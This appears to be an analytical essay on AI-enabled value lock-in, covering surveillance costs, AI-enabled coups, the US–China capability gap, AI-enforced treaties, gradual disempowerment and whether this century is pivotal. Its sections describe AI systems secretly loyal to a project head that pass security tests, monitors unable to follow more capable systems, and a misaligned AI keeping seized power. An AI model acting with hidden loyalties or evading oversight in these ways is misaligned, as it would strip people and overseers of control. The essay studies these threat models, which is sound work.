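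*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments' dependence on their citizens has protected people even without elections. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing recruits had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing everyone else, and they tend to be less responsive to the public. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It could need its citizens even less than oil states do, because AI could replace the human police that oil states still rely on.

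AI could make general strikes much less powerful. A strike by all workers would stop more than half of a country's production if people do 60% of the work, but would be a minor nuisance if they do only 5%.

### What it would cost to watch everyone

The most demanding kind of surveillance would have an AI about as capable as a person watch each human at all hours. When Finnveden and colleagues considered the cost in 2022, a set of eight Nvidia A100 chips rented for about $10 an hour and together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Renting one set for a year would cost $87,600. Renting one for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's output in 2022.

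Computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade. At those rates, a hundredfold fall in cost, to $7 trillion, would take about 8 to 26 years. Current chip technology is approaching physical limits, but AGI might speed up hardware research and would probably make the world much richer.

A newer estimate can start from the prices AI companies charge. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), from the US government's standards agency, lists this Chinese model's prices as $1.74 per million tokens read and $3.48 per million written. One copy continuously writing out its thoughts about a person at 10 tokens a second, roughly three times as fast as people talk, would cost about $1,100 a year. A lighter system might read 100,000 tokens a day, enough to cover much of what a person says, hears and types, and write 1,000 tokens of notes, for about $65 a year. The table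 compares these costs with current world output of roughly $120 trillion.

| Kind of watcher | Cost per person per year | Cost for 8 billion people | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized hardware at the 2022 price | $87,600 | $700 trillion | 580% |
| The same hardware, 100 times cheaper | $876 | $7 trillion | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking constantly | $1,100 | $8.8 trillion | 7% |
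| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reading a daily transcript | $65 | $520 billion | 0.4% |

The comparison is loose, because DeepSeek V4 Pro can't do everything a human watcher could. The figures also leave out cameras, microphones and the robots that would make arrests. And no one could buy this much computing at list price, because there aren't enough chips. Still, a constant watcher that works in text already costs nearly as little as the hundredfold fall would imply, and the lighter version would be affordable if the chips existed.

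A dominant institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone this closely. Finnveden and colleagues think it would mainly have to stop people from gaining weapons that could destroy or rival it, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. One watcher for every hundred people would cost $7 trillion even at the 2022 price. The institution might not need to censor ideas, unless some of them could change its AI systems' goals. It could even let people vote to change its laws, as long as they couldn't overthrow it.

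The watchers would make mistakes, but a serious plot would take many steps. If each of five steps had a 10% chance of escaping notice, the whole plot would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping notice. This assumes that the chances are independent, but watchers that are copies of one system share the same weaknesses, so plotters who found one blind spot could use it to hide all five steps.

Monitoring other AI systems would also be difficult. A monitor may not understand what a much more capable system is planning, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own. It could enforce that ban only if nobody outside its reach was building such AI, so how an institution would gain worldwide power matters much more than how cheap surveillance is.

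### Whether the great powers would have to agree

MacAskill relied on *AGI and Lock-in* for his claim that AI could lock in values. The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that the agreement among great powers assumed in the paper amounts to "(near) world peace". He thinks it utopian to expect this while climate change puts those powers under growing stress.

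But Finnveden and colleagues claimed only that a lasting order is feasible, and they thought that less agreement might be enough. A conqueror wouldn't need anyone's consent, and Schliesser himself observes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of long-lived values came from conquest. Schliesser's objection therefore doesn't refute the claim about feasibility, but anyone who thinks a lasting order is likely has to explain how one could arise among powers that don't trust one another.

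Schliesser also thinks that rivalry between states helps keep many values alive. He points out that the Hundred Schools of Thought, MacAskill's example of a culture still open to change, belonged to China's Warring States period. That period ended with the Qin conquest, so rivalry protected variety only while no state was strong enough to conquer the others.

### Seizure by a small group

A few people might use AI to take over an already powerful country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace human staff with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI project could build systems that were secretly loyal to her, and these could pass security tests, enter military service and later act on her orders. Or officials with sole access to the best AI could use it to plan, persuade,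 hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to act openly.

Each of these would reduce the number of people a plotter had to trust. If every recruit has a 2% chance of informing the authorities, a plot that needs a hundred people has a 13% chance of staying secret, compared with 90% for a plot that needs five. A coup with few human participants could therefore succeed in an established democracy, where plotters would otherwise struggle to find enough willing soldiers.

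Governments could make a coup harder by auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and buying from several independent suppliers. If an army used three truly independent suppliers, each with a 5% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three had done so would be 1 in 8,000. But using several suppliers would help only if the loyal systems could stop the disloyal ones, since a third of an army might be enough for a coup.

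The plotters would have to give AI systems control of the country's weapons, and they couldn't ask many people to check those systems, because most people would oppose the plot. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, it might keep the power for itself.

A coup would also give its leaders control of only one country. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill says that a country could lock in its institutions indefinitely if it later dominated the world or could permanently keep a share of world power. A coup in a country without a large lead would therefore need something else to protect its result, such as a lasting advantage for defenders.

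### One country's lead

Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that the only scenario in MacAskill's book that might let one power take over the world is the sudden AI breakthrough in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Hanson has long doubted that such a breakthrough will happen. If he is right, a country would have to gain an advantage over rivals whose AI is nearly as good as its own.

The leading countries, the United States and China, have so far been close in AI capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the United States had developed every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. NIST put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of two months, but DeepSeek chose which results to report, whereas NIST chose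 its tests in advance and included some unpublished ones. As a US government agency, NIST could be biased, but its estimate is close to Epoch's average.

An eight-month lag can mean a large difference in ability. On the scale NIST uses, each additional 200 points triples the odds that a model will solve a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving a typical hard task, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a 7% chance.

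The gap may be closing for some abilities and not for others. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Those open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese. But another Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% overall in cyberattack tests by the same institute and its American counterpart, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the tests gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can turn the flaw into a working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). A lead in cyberattack ability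 matters for conquest because a country might use it to disable a rival's weapons.

Forecasts of the gap also differ. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes the researcher Samm Sacks, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs.

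A lead in AI that looks too small for taking over the world, such as seven months, could briefly become a large one without any single sudden jump. Suppose AI research becomes ten times faster once AI reaches a certain level, and one country gets there seven months before another. In those seven months, the first country would make 70 months' worth of progress at today's pace. The second country would then speed up too, so the first would have only those seven months to turn its better AI into factories, weapons and control over its rival. A rival with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them before it lost the ability to do so.

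The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and measurements so far don't show how much research will speed up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of many tests had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. But it also found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so closed models must have been improving faster than usual, or in jumps. Neither figure shows what would happen if AI did almost all the research.

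Comparisons of models also leave out how many copies each country can run. If two countries had equally good AI but one had ten times as many chips, it could have ten times as many AI soldiers, engineers and surveillance agents. A country could therefore become dominant even if its rivals' models were always as good as its own.

### Many competing developers

Competition between companies might prevent anyone from enforcing a lasting order. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. Some of them started in other industries. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan trained it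 entirely on Chinese chips, so a foreign government couldn't have prevented the training by withholding Nvidia chips.

Gul points out that China would stay at the frontier even if one or two of its companies failed. This makes it less likely that one company will outgrow all the others, and harder for one country to eliminate another's AI industry. If AI systems from rival developers guard different parts of a government, a hidden loyalty in one developer's systems is also less dangerous.

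But even if a country has dozens of AI companies, its government could take them over or order them to serve its army, and could then use the whole industry's models and chips. The US government has already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for 19 days, although that falls far short of taking over a company. The number of developers is therefore better evidence of whether a company could take over a country than of whether a government could. Popularity on a marketplace is also a poor measure of military strength, since customers often choose models because they are cheap.

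Open-weight models spread abilities more widely, and their four-month lag behind the leading models gives a would-be ruler little time with software that nobody else can match. But a dissident group with an excellent model and a few hundred chips would be weak against a government with the same model and millions of chips. Competition protects against dominance mainly if the competitors also have their own hardware and means of force.

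### Treaties that AI enforces

Rivals that can't defeat one another might still create a lasting order by agreement. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that two countries could design all their military and police AI to obey a treaty, so that neither government could order its forces to break it.

Such a treaty could benefit both sides. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 units. Country A would have a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. A can expect 50 units from a war, and B can expect 30. Both would do better under any agreement that gave A between 50 and 70 units and B the rest. They may still fight if B believes A will grow stronger and demand everything later. A treaty that A's army would enforce against A's government could remove that fear.

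This answers part of Schliesser's objection, because the countries would need only a shared interest in avoiding war. They could still dislike each other and keep different values at home. But each would have to be sure that the other's AI was loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI system's goals from its weights, which they can't yet do reliably.

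Even a perfect method of reading weights would work only on systems that inspectors could find. A government might show them a loyal army and hide a disloyal one in a secret data centre. But verification might not have to catch everything. If the treaty's forces outnumbered any force a government could hide by a hundred to one, the hidden force might be too weak to matter, unless it had weapons that could destroy the larger force in a single attack.

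A treaty between two countries also couldn't bind a third that hadn't signed it. If the third country later overtook them, the treaty might fail even while both signatories were still obeying it. And MacAskill doesn't assume that countries would want such treaties to last forever. A government might accept a binding agreement for 20 years that it would refuse for a million, so AI-enforced treaties wouldn't by themselves imply a permanent order.

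### Losing influence without a plan

People can lose control without anyone seeking it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence because of competition. A company that replaces its managers with better and faster AI can undercut one that keeps them. A government that automates its army and economy can outmatch one that doesn't. Each has a reason to keep replacing people even if everyone would prefer to stop.

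The effects would spread from one part of society to another. If wages fell, people would have less influence over what companies produced. Companies that profited from automation could spend some of their profits persuading voters and politicians to permit more automation. States would then depend less on their citizens, so citizens would find it harder to demand a share of the profits. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to write and explain the laws and decide how to apply them.

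Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people stay prosperous but have little say in how the economy develops, and a severe one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. In both, the loss of influence could be practically irreversible, because people would no longer have the money, jobs or military role that had once let them resist. This could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner, since owners would face the same competition.

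Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include feedback that worsens each problem but none that slows it, and that they show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious resistance. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and countermovements, and perhaps split over AI long before it can do everything. Different political systems may also adopt it at different speeds. He compares this to a bank run, in which the expectation of a collapse changes events whether or not it was correct. He proposes the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social break caused by the expectation of superhuman AI.

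This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the decline and coordinate to stop it, but they argue that pressures in one part of society would undermine resistance in another. Neither paper measures how strong those pressures are compared with an organised public. Protesters have much more power while the state still needs their work, so opposition could change the outcome if it came before automation but might achieve nothing afterwards. The conflicts Jedlička describes might also make things worse if a frightened government responded by automating its police.

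Humans could lose their influence without a stable order replacing it. AI-run companies and states might go on competing for millions of years, with their aims constantly changing. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* also raises a related objection, that MacAskill treats two different processes as one. The first is a takeover, in which one power with stable values imposes them on everyone. The second is evolution among competitors, in which no one is in charge and the values that spread best eventually become the most common.

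After a takeover, the long-run future depends on who won, so changing who wins or what they value could have lasting effects. Under open-ended competition, competitors' original values may matter little, because everyone has to adopt whatever competes best or lose ground. Early choices could then have a predictable effect mainly by affecting whether the competition continues.

Each process can also lead to the other. Competition could eliminate rivals until a single power remained, or a treaty could halt it while several powers with different values survived. Hanson sees a danger in trying to halt competition, because a central body strong enough to regulate it might also be strong enough to impose its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than under continued competition. Spreading power among many rivals avoids that danger but strengthens the pressure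 to replace people, which Kulveit and colleagues describe.

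## Whether the years before AGI are unusually influential

If AGI lets people lock in the course of the long-run future, those alive shortly before it arrives may have more influence than almost anyone else who ever lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", meaning that humanity's new powers made the next few centuries its most dangerous and decisive. He never argued for this at length in print. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill concluded that the claim, as he interpreted it, was "quite unlikely to be true".

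He defined a time's influence as the expected good a person could do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time instead of investing them. He meant the definition to help altruists choose between acting now and saving. At a 5% return after inflation, savings grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the savings' share of the economy grows about sevenfold over the same period. An altruist therefore has a strong reason to save unless today's opportunities are unusually good.

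Under this definition, influence depends partly on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, would have lived at a pivotal time without being influential. So even if AGI's arrival determines a great deal, the people living before it are influential only if they understand enough to improve the outcome.

### A prior of 1 in 100 million

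MacAskill's main argument starts from the self-sampling assumption, under which people set their probabilities, before looking at any evidence, as if they were a random member of everyone who ever lives. If a hundred trillion people will live, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 would take evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about 10 million. A good medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance multiplies the odds that a treatment works by about 3.

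MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is suspicious, because it is more likely to result from a mistake in reasoning than to be true. People often rightly believe very improbable things, such as the order of a shuffled pack of cards, which has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, the likelier explanation is that nobody shuffled them, and MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is suspicious in the same way. People easily overrate events they can see for themselves. In the third century BC the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king did so, but his dynasty, the Qin, did not last.

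*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), which gives an earlier version of the argument, starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance that this century is the most influential. It then supposes that one ordinary century in a hundred would also seem the most influential to people living in it, as those of the Reformation or the world wars might have. In that case, the fact that our century seems the most influential multiplies the odds by at most 100, which raises the chance to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called it very unstable.

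### Why early times may matter more

Toby Ord replied in the comments that the starting probability was wrong. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, so earlier centuries are more likely to be decisive. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that hasn't happened in n periods a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the next century would be about 1 in 2,000. But because the population has grown enormously, Ord preferred to count by lives. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with another standard prior. Ordinary evidence could then push it above 10%.

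MacAskill objected that, under the same rule, the first human should have expected a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if billions more were certain to follow. Ord answered that he wouldn't apply the rule to strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one later. He also objected that MacAskill's approach implied that extinction or permanent lock-in next century was almost impossible.

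Ord has the better argument about when a lock-in might happen, because a lock-in rules out later ones. His 5% is less useful as an estimate of influence, because a lock-in could decide the long-run future this century without anyone having been able to steer it.

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, objects instead that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes an astronomical number of people will live, whereas Parfit worried that they might not. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) explains that when the population size (N) is uncertain, the right prior is the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. A million people are 1 in 7,700 of that generation, so this possibility alone contributes a probability of about 1 in 77,000, however many people live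 if humanity survives.

This reply supports the case about extinction more than the case about AI, because nearly all the extra probability comes from futures with few people, while lasting institutions matter most in futures with many. Someone who assumes a long future and asks whether we will be among its most influential people still has to start from MacAskill's very low prior.

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky argues that any view of humanity's place in time has to accept something strange. He thinks technology for settling the galaxy may arrive this century. If it took 100,000 years instead, the difference would be less than a pixel on a chart of the galaxy's whole history. Believing that humanity will never settle the galaxy takes great confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of future people or the certainty of extinction. Karnofsky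 puts the probability that it never will above 50%, but would find it strange to call that outcome overwhelmingly likely.

This weakens MacAskill's argument but doesn't refute it. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If a hundred trillion will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion or so is 1 in 1,000, and anyone who expects a long future has to accept that coincidence. If the million most influential people all belong to that early group, our chance of being among them rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 would still take evidence that multiplied the odds by about 10,000.

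MacAskill accepted that living early in history is important evidence that our time is unusually influential. Everyone still lives on one planet, where one group can reach all the others almost instantly and a given sum is a larger share of all wealth than it would be in a richer future. Growth is also unusually fast and can't stay that way, because even at 2% a year, the economy in 10,000 years would be 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. If fast growth brings dangerous or decisive inventions sooner, the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, as he concluded. But that doesn't show that they are alive now, and a donor who can pass money on for 200 years needs to know which century matters most.

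### Whether later people will know more

MacAskill also argues that influence has been rising because knowledge has increased. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and regarded slavery as natural. We would prefer that such a person had passed resources on to us rather than tried to improve the distant future directly. Even in 1970, nobody had developed the idea of nuclear winter, and population ethics was not yet a serious field. If people in 2200 understand both the world and morality much better than we do, they could achieve more with the same money.

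Mogensen points out that this argument requires us to be more influential than everyone before us, which is the kind of claim that random sampling makes improbable. He also thinks it makes the wrong comparison, because an altruist has to choose between spending and investing today. If the two had always been equally valuable and had risen in value together, the upward trend would give no reason to invest instead of spend. It is also often unclear whether an activity counts as spending or investing. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending.

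Lock-in creates a further problem, because knowledge is useful only to people who can still act on it. Suppose that in 2050 an AI-run institution settles how the world is governed. People in 2150 might see what it got wrong but be unable to change it. The trend since 1600 is weak evidence about this, because no event in that period left later generations unable to change course in this way.

### How strong the evidence from AI is

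The case that AI makes this time influential depends on three claims: that AGI will arrive this century, that its arrival will have lasting effects, and that people beforehand can improve those effects. Progress in AI is strong evidence for the first claim. It also differs from the evidence that misled people in earlier centuries, who had no machines that could do scientific research. But better models provide little direct evidence that institutions will last, and even less that anyone can tell a good intervention from a bad one. The case for lasting institutions rests on arguments about error correction, loyalty and the removal of rivals.

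Suppose someone gives the claim about timing a probability of 90%, the claim about lasting effects 30% if AGI arrives, and the claim about improvement 20% if the effects last. The probability that all three are true is then about 5%. For it to be 1 in 100 million with the 90% unchanged, the other two probabilities would have to multiply to about 1 in 90 million. It is hard to see what could justify such confidence that AI will not have lasting effects or that nobody can improve them. The low prior is a good reason to look for mistakes in the argument and to lower these guesses, but it does not justify treating the conclusion as practically impossible.

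However, the 5% is the chance of living at a very influential time, and a later time could be even more influential. MacAskill originally asked whether we are among the most influential people of all time. Progress in AI can't rule out that people a thousand years from now will have better opportunities to influence the future, unless AI prevents them from having any.

### Why MacAskill changed his mind

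By 2025 MacAskill was working almost entirely on preparing for AGI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had been informally comparing two ways of making predictions. One is to assume that broad trends will continue and to distrust claims that the present is special. The other is to try to understand the causes at work, even when they imply a sharp break. He thought people who used the second had made better predictions about the spread of Covid-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

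This is limited support for his new view. He admitted that he hadn't kept a formal record, so he may have remembered the successes more easily than the failures. He also said that "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, did not share many of his views. All four cases concern changes over months or years. They show that some people are good at noticing fast trends, which helps in predicting when AGI will arrive, but none tests a prediction about what will last for thousands of years.

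He also argued more specifically that the next five to ten years are special. Investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, and it can do that only once. If spending started at 0.5% of world output and its share doubled every year, it would reach 64% after seven years and could not double again. If AGI depends mainly on spending, it is therefore more likely to arrive during this burst of investment than in an ordinary decade. If the burst ends without AGI, progress may slow.

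### What a one-third fall in variance means

In his Forethought essay of August 2025, MacAskill guessed that the expected variance in the future's value would fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be either worthless (0) or excellent (1), with equal chances. The variance is then 0.25, and a fall of a third would take it to about 0.17. Two very different centuries could produce this:

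- There is a one-in-three chance that events this century completely settle which future we get, and a two-in-three chance that they have no effect on it.
- Events this century are certain to change the chance of an excellent future from 50% to either 79% or 21%, but they don't settle it.

MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement, and he doesn't calculate it from the probabilities of particular events. He bases it partly on the prospect of AGI, citing a Metaculus forecast that gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2100. For AGI alone to account for the estimate, the variance would have to fall by an average of 37% in the cases where AGI arrived.

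MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to turn a small lead into dominance for one country or alliance. Its leaders would have good reasons to build surveillance, for example to stop people making bioweapons, and the same surveillance would protect their own power. They could also think it reckless not to entrench their values, since a liberal government might fear being replaced one day by fascists, or a fascist government by liberals. This account of their motives is believable, but the estimate also depends on whether they would succeed.

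A one-third fall in the variance would be enormous for one century out of the ten million or so for which Earth may stay habitable, but a single later century might settle the remaining two-thirds. The figure also describes how much will be determined, whereas MacAskill's 2020 definition concerns how much good someone can do with a given amount of resources. The variance could fall by a third even if nobody alive could affect the outcome. So his two positions don't strictly contradict each other, although he clearly now takes the possibility that the present is influential much more seriously.

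### Whether society is still malleable

Events this century can greatly reduce the variance only if a lot is still undecided. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares present-day society to molten glass, which people can still shape before it sets. Schliesser complains that the book never offers a measure of how malleable society is, or thorough evidence that it is unusually malleable now. He adds that MacAskill writes of a "single global culture", which suggests that some of the glass has already set.

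The complaint is fair, and the 2025 essay doesn't answer it. Pointing to the variety of values in the world wouldn't be enough, because variety doesn't show how easily values change. The members of a hundred different religions could all be impossible to persuade, while a society with a single ideology could drop it after one bad war. A better measure of how easily values change would compare similar efforts at different times, such as how much campaigning it took to change a law and how long the change lasted.

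Schliesser has shown that the evidence is missing, not that society is rigid. The argument about AI also depends only on whether the rules and people that will control advanced AI are open to influence, not on whether all of society is. Developers often rewrite the documents that guide their models, which suggests that these rules aren't fixed yet. But the companies do the rewriting, so this is weak evidence about what outsiders could change.

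### When AGI might arrive

The Forethought essay also cited a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, again from Metaculus. Some prominent forecasts now put AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, he had said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June that it was three to five years away.

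In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). If the 77% chance by 2045 came from a constant yearly chance starting in 2025, the chance before 2028 would be only about one in six.

These forecasts don't all use the same definition of AGI. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" to mean roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test" of whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. An AI-run institution that no longer needed people would require more than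 Legg's milestone, since its systems would have to replace soldiers and engineers as well as typical office workers. So years could pass between Minimal AGI and any possibility of lock-in.

Hassabis and Legg can see unreleased models, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. But they work for the same company, which benefits if investors think AGI is close, so their forecasts are not independent evidence. Ord expects a longer wait. Wiblin's summary of a 2026 interview with Ord gives Ord's median date for transformative AI as 2038. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, another summary of the interview, reports that he considers an explosion of AI improving itself unlikely but credible. He recommends a mixture of work that would be useful whether AGI arrived next year or after 2040.

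All these dates fall within the expected lifetimes of most people alive today, so the disagreement hardly affects whether this century is unusually influential, but it greatly affects how long people have to prepare. Whether a given effort achieves more if AGI comes early is a separate question.

### Before, during or after

The most influential years could come before AGI exists. MacAskill thinks the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology for lasting control, because a group that is secure for a few years could use that time to develop the technology. Governments and companies also still need people's work, which gives people influence they may later lose.

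The period of rapid change after AGI could instead be the most influential. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill imagines the technological progress of the past hundred years happening in ten. Only three months would pass between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last little more than a day. Human thinking and institutions would not speed up to match. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, said that the group would probably have acted much more aggressively with only 24 hours to decide. The stakes might therefore be highest when people were least able to use their resources well. By MacAskill's definition, such a period would be pivotal but might not be especially influential.

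People could also have more influence after AGI arrives, if AI advisers helped them understand what to do. MacAskill thinks society can leave many, but not all, of its problems to a superintelligent AI that shares human goals. This revives his argument about knowledge, because better-informed people may be only a few years away instead of centuries. At a 5% return, money grows by just 16% in three years, so almost all the benefit of waiting would come from better advice.

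An example in his 2020 chapter shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of making the right decision today and would have an 80% chance with better information. Waiting is better if the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime is below 25%, because a 75% chance of still being able to act, multiplied by 80%, is 60%. Someone concerned with how settlers should divide the stars could probably wait for AGI's advice. That probably wouldn't work for someone concerned with who controls the first AGI, because somebody would already control it by the time it could advise them.

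## Whether anyone can use that influence predictably

Even if events this century will settle much of the long-run future, a particular person, charity or research group might be unable to improve the result. The result might already be fixed, nobody might know which changes would be improvements, or the influence of governments and AI companies might outweigh everyone else's. People also have to choose which AGI arrival date to plan for, since work that suits one date may be useless for another.

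### If the outcome is already fixed

Competition between values, or agreement after moral reflection, could make the outcome the same whatever anyone does now. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that reflection will lead everyone to a great future. If there are moral truths, the correct view may be too alien for people to want to act on it. If there are none, people who start with different values are unlikely to end up with the same highly specific ones. They find it more plausible that only some people will come to care about what is best and will bargain with everyone else, though threats and extortion could ruin the bargains. The result would then depend partly on who had power when the bargaining started, so people could still influence it.

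The case against the view that competition will determine everything is weaker. It relies on the possibility that a treaty or a dominant power will stop the competition, and nobody can be sure that either will. Someone who strongly suspects that the outcome is already determined has less reason to work on it, even without being convinced.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, models how much this suspicion should matter. In their sense, a civilisation "flourishes" if it survives and reaches a mostly great future. They use a council vote to compare two kinds of uncertainty. In a version of their example, a bill has a 10% chance of passing in each of two cities. In the first, most council members are against the bill but will listen to arguments. In the second, the members will all do what the mayor wants, and she has already decided,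 but outsiders think there is a 10% chance that she is in favour. A campaigner who visits the members might change the result in the first city but almost certainly not in the second.

The same goes for a 10% chance of flourishing. If we ran many copies of our civilisation with differences too small for anyone to notice, and the outcome were truly open, about a tenth of the surviving copies would flourish. If the outcome had always been settled, either nearly all of them would flourish or nearly none would, and the 10% would only be our confidence that nearly all would.

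Now suppose that some effort would raise the odds of flourishing by half, whatever they were beforehand. In the open case, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, so the chance rises from 10% to 14.3%. In the settled case, suppose there is a 10% probability that the true chance is 99.9% and a 90% probability that it is 0.01%. The same effort would raise the chance from 99.9% to 99.93%, or from 0.01% to 0.015%. The average gain is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, about 1/550 of the gain in the open case.

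Moorhouse and Attubato state this generally. Let p be the true fraction of surviving copies that flourish, and let α be the amount that a unit of effort adds to the logarithm of the odds. The effort then raises the chance of flourishing by about αp(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and tiny when p is near 0 or 1. Someone who doesn't know p should expect a gain of

$$\alpha\left[\bar p(1-\bar p)-\operatorname{Var}(p)\right]$$

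where p̄ is their average estimate of p and Var(p) is the variance of their uncertainty about it. For a fixed average, more uncertainty always means a smaller expected gain. If someone is certain that p is exactly 0 or 1 but doesn't know which, the two terms cancel and the expected gain is zero.

Ordinary uncertainty has a much milder effect. If every value of p is equally likely, the expected gain is a third lower than if p were known to be one half. The Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point in statistics that puts extra weight on values near 0 and 1, halves it. Moorhouse's best guess puts most of the weight very close to zero, perhaps 10% on values between 0.1 and 0.95, and a little near 1. This lowers the expected gain by about 60%, which Forethought's newsletter summary describes as making the work look about half as promising.

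He arrived at this shape by considering how flourishing might come about. If the value of the future is the product of many independent factors, nearly all civilisations will do badly on at least one, so very few will flourish. But good habits of reasoning or working institutions might improve themselves, in which case a civilisation past some threshold would have a good chance of a great future. He also thinks our civilisation looks more undecided than it might have, since it is neither obviously heading for a narrow-minded world government nor conspicuously cautious and cooperative. This is an impression, and a civilisation whose fate was settled might also look undecided to the people living in it.

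Work on survival has the same problem to a lesser degree. Nuclear near misses suggest that survival isn't guaranteed, and it is easy to describe ways humanity could survive, so Moorhouse and Attubato think people know more about the chance of survival than about the chance of flourishing. On their numbers, correcting for this problem makes survival work about twice as promising relative to flourishing work. That is modest compared with the gap in MacAskill's illustration, where perfecting the surviving future would gain 36 times as much as removing all the risk to survival. The correction would reduce 36 to about 18.

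A bigger weakness of the model is that it treats α as the same however likely flourishing is. In the second city, the result seems settled because the mayor has decided, but one adviser who can change her mind has more influence than a hundred campaigners have in the first city. Similarly, if the future depends on a few leaders of an AI project, a handful of insiders could have great influence over it while outsiders have almost none. Moorhouse and Attubato acknowledge that α varies enormously between problems.

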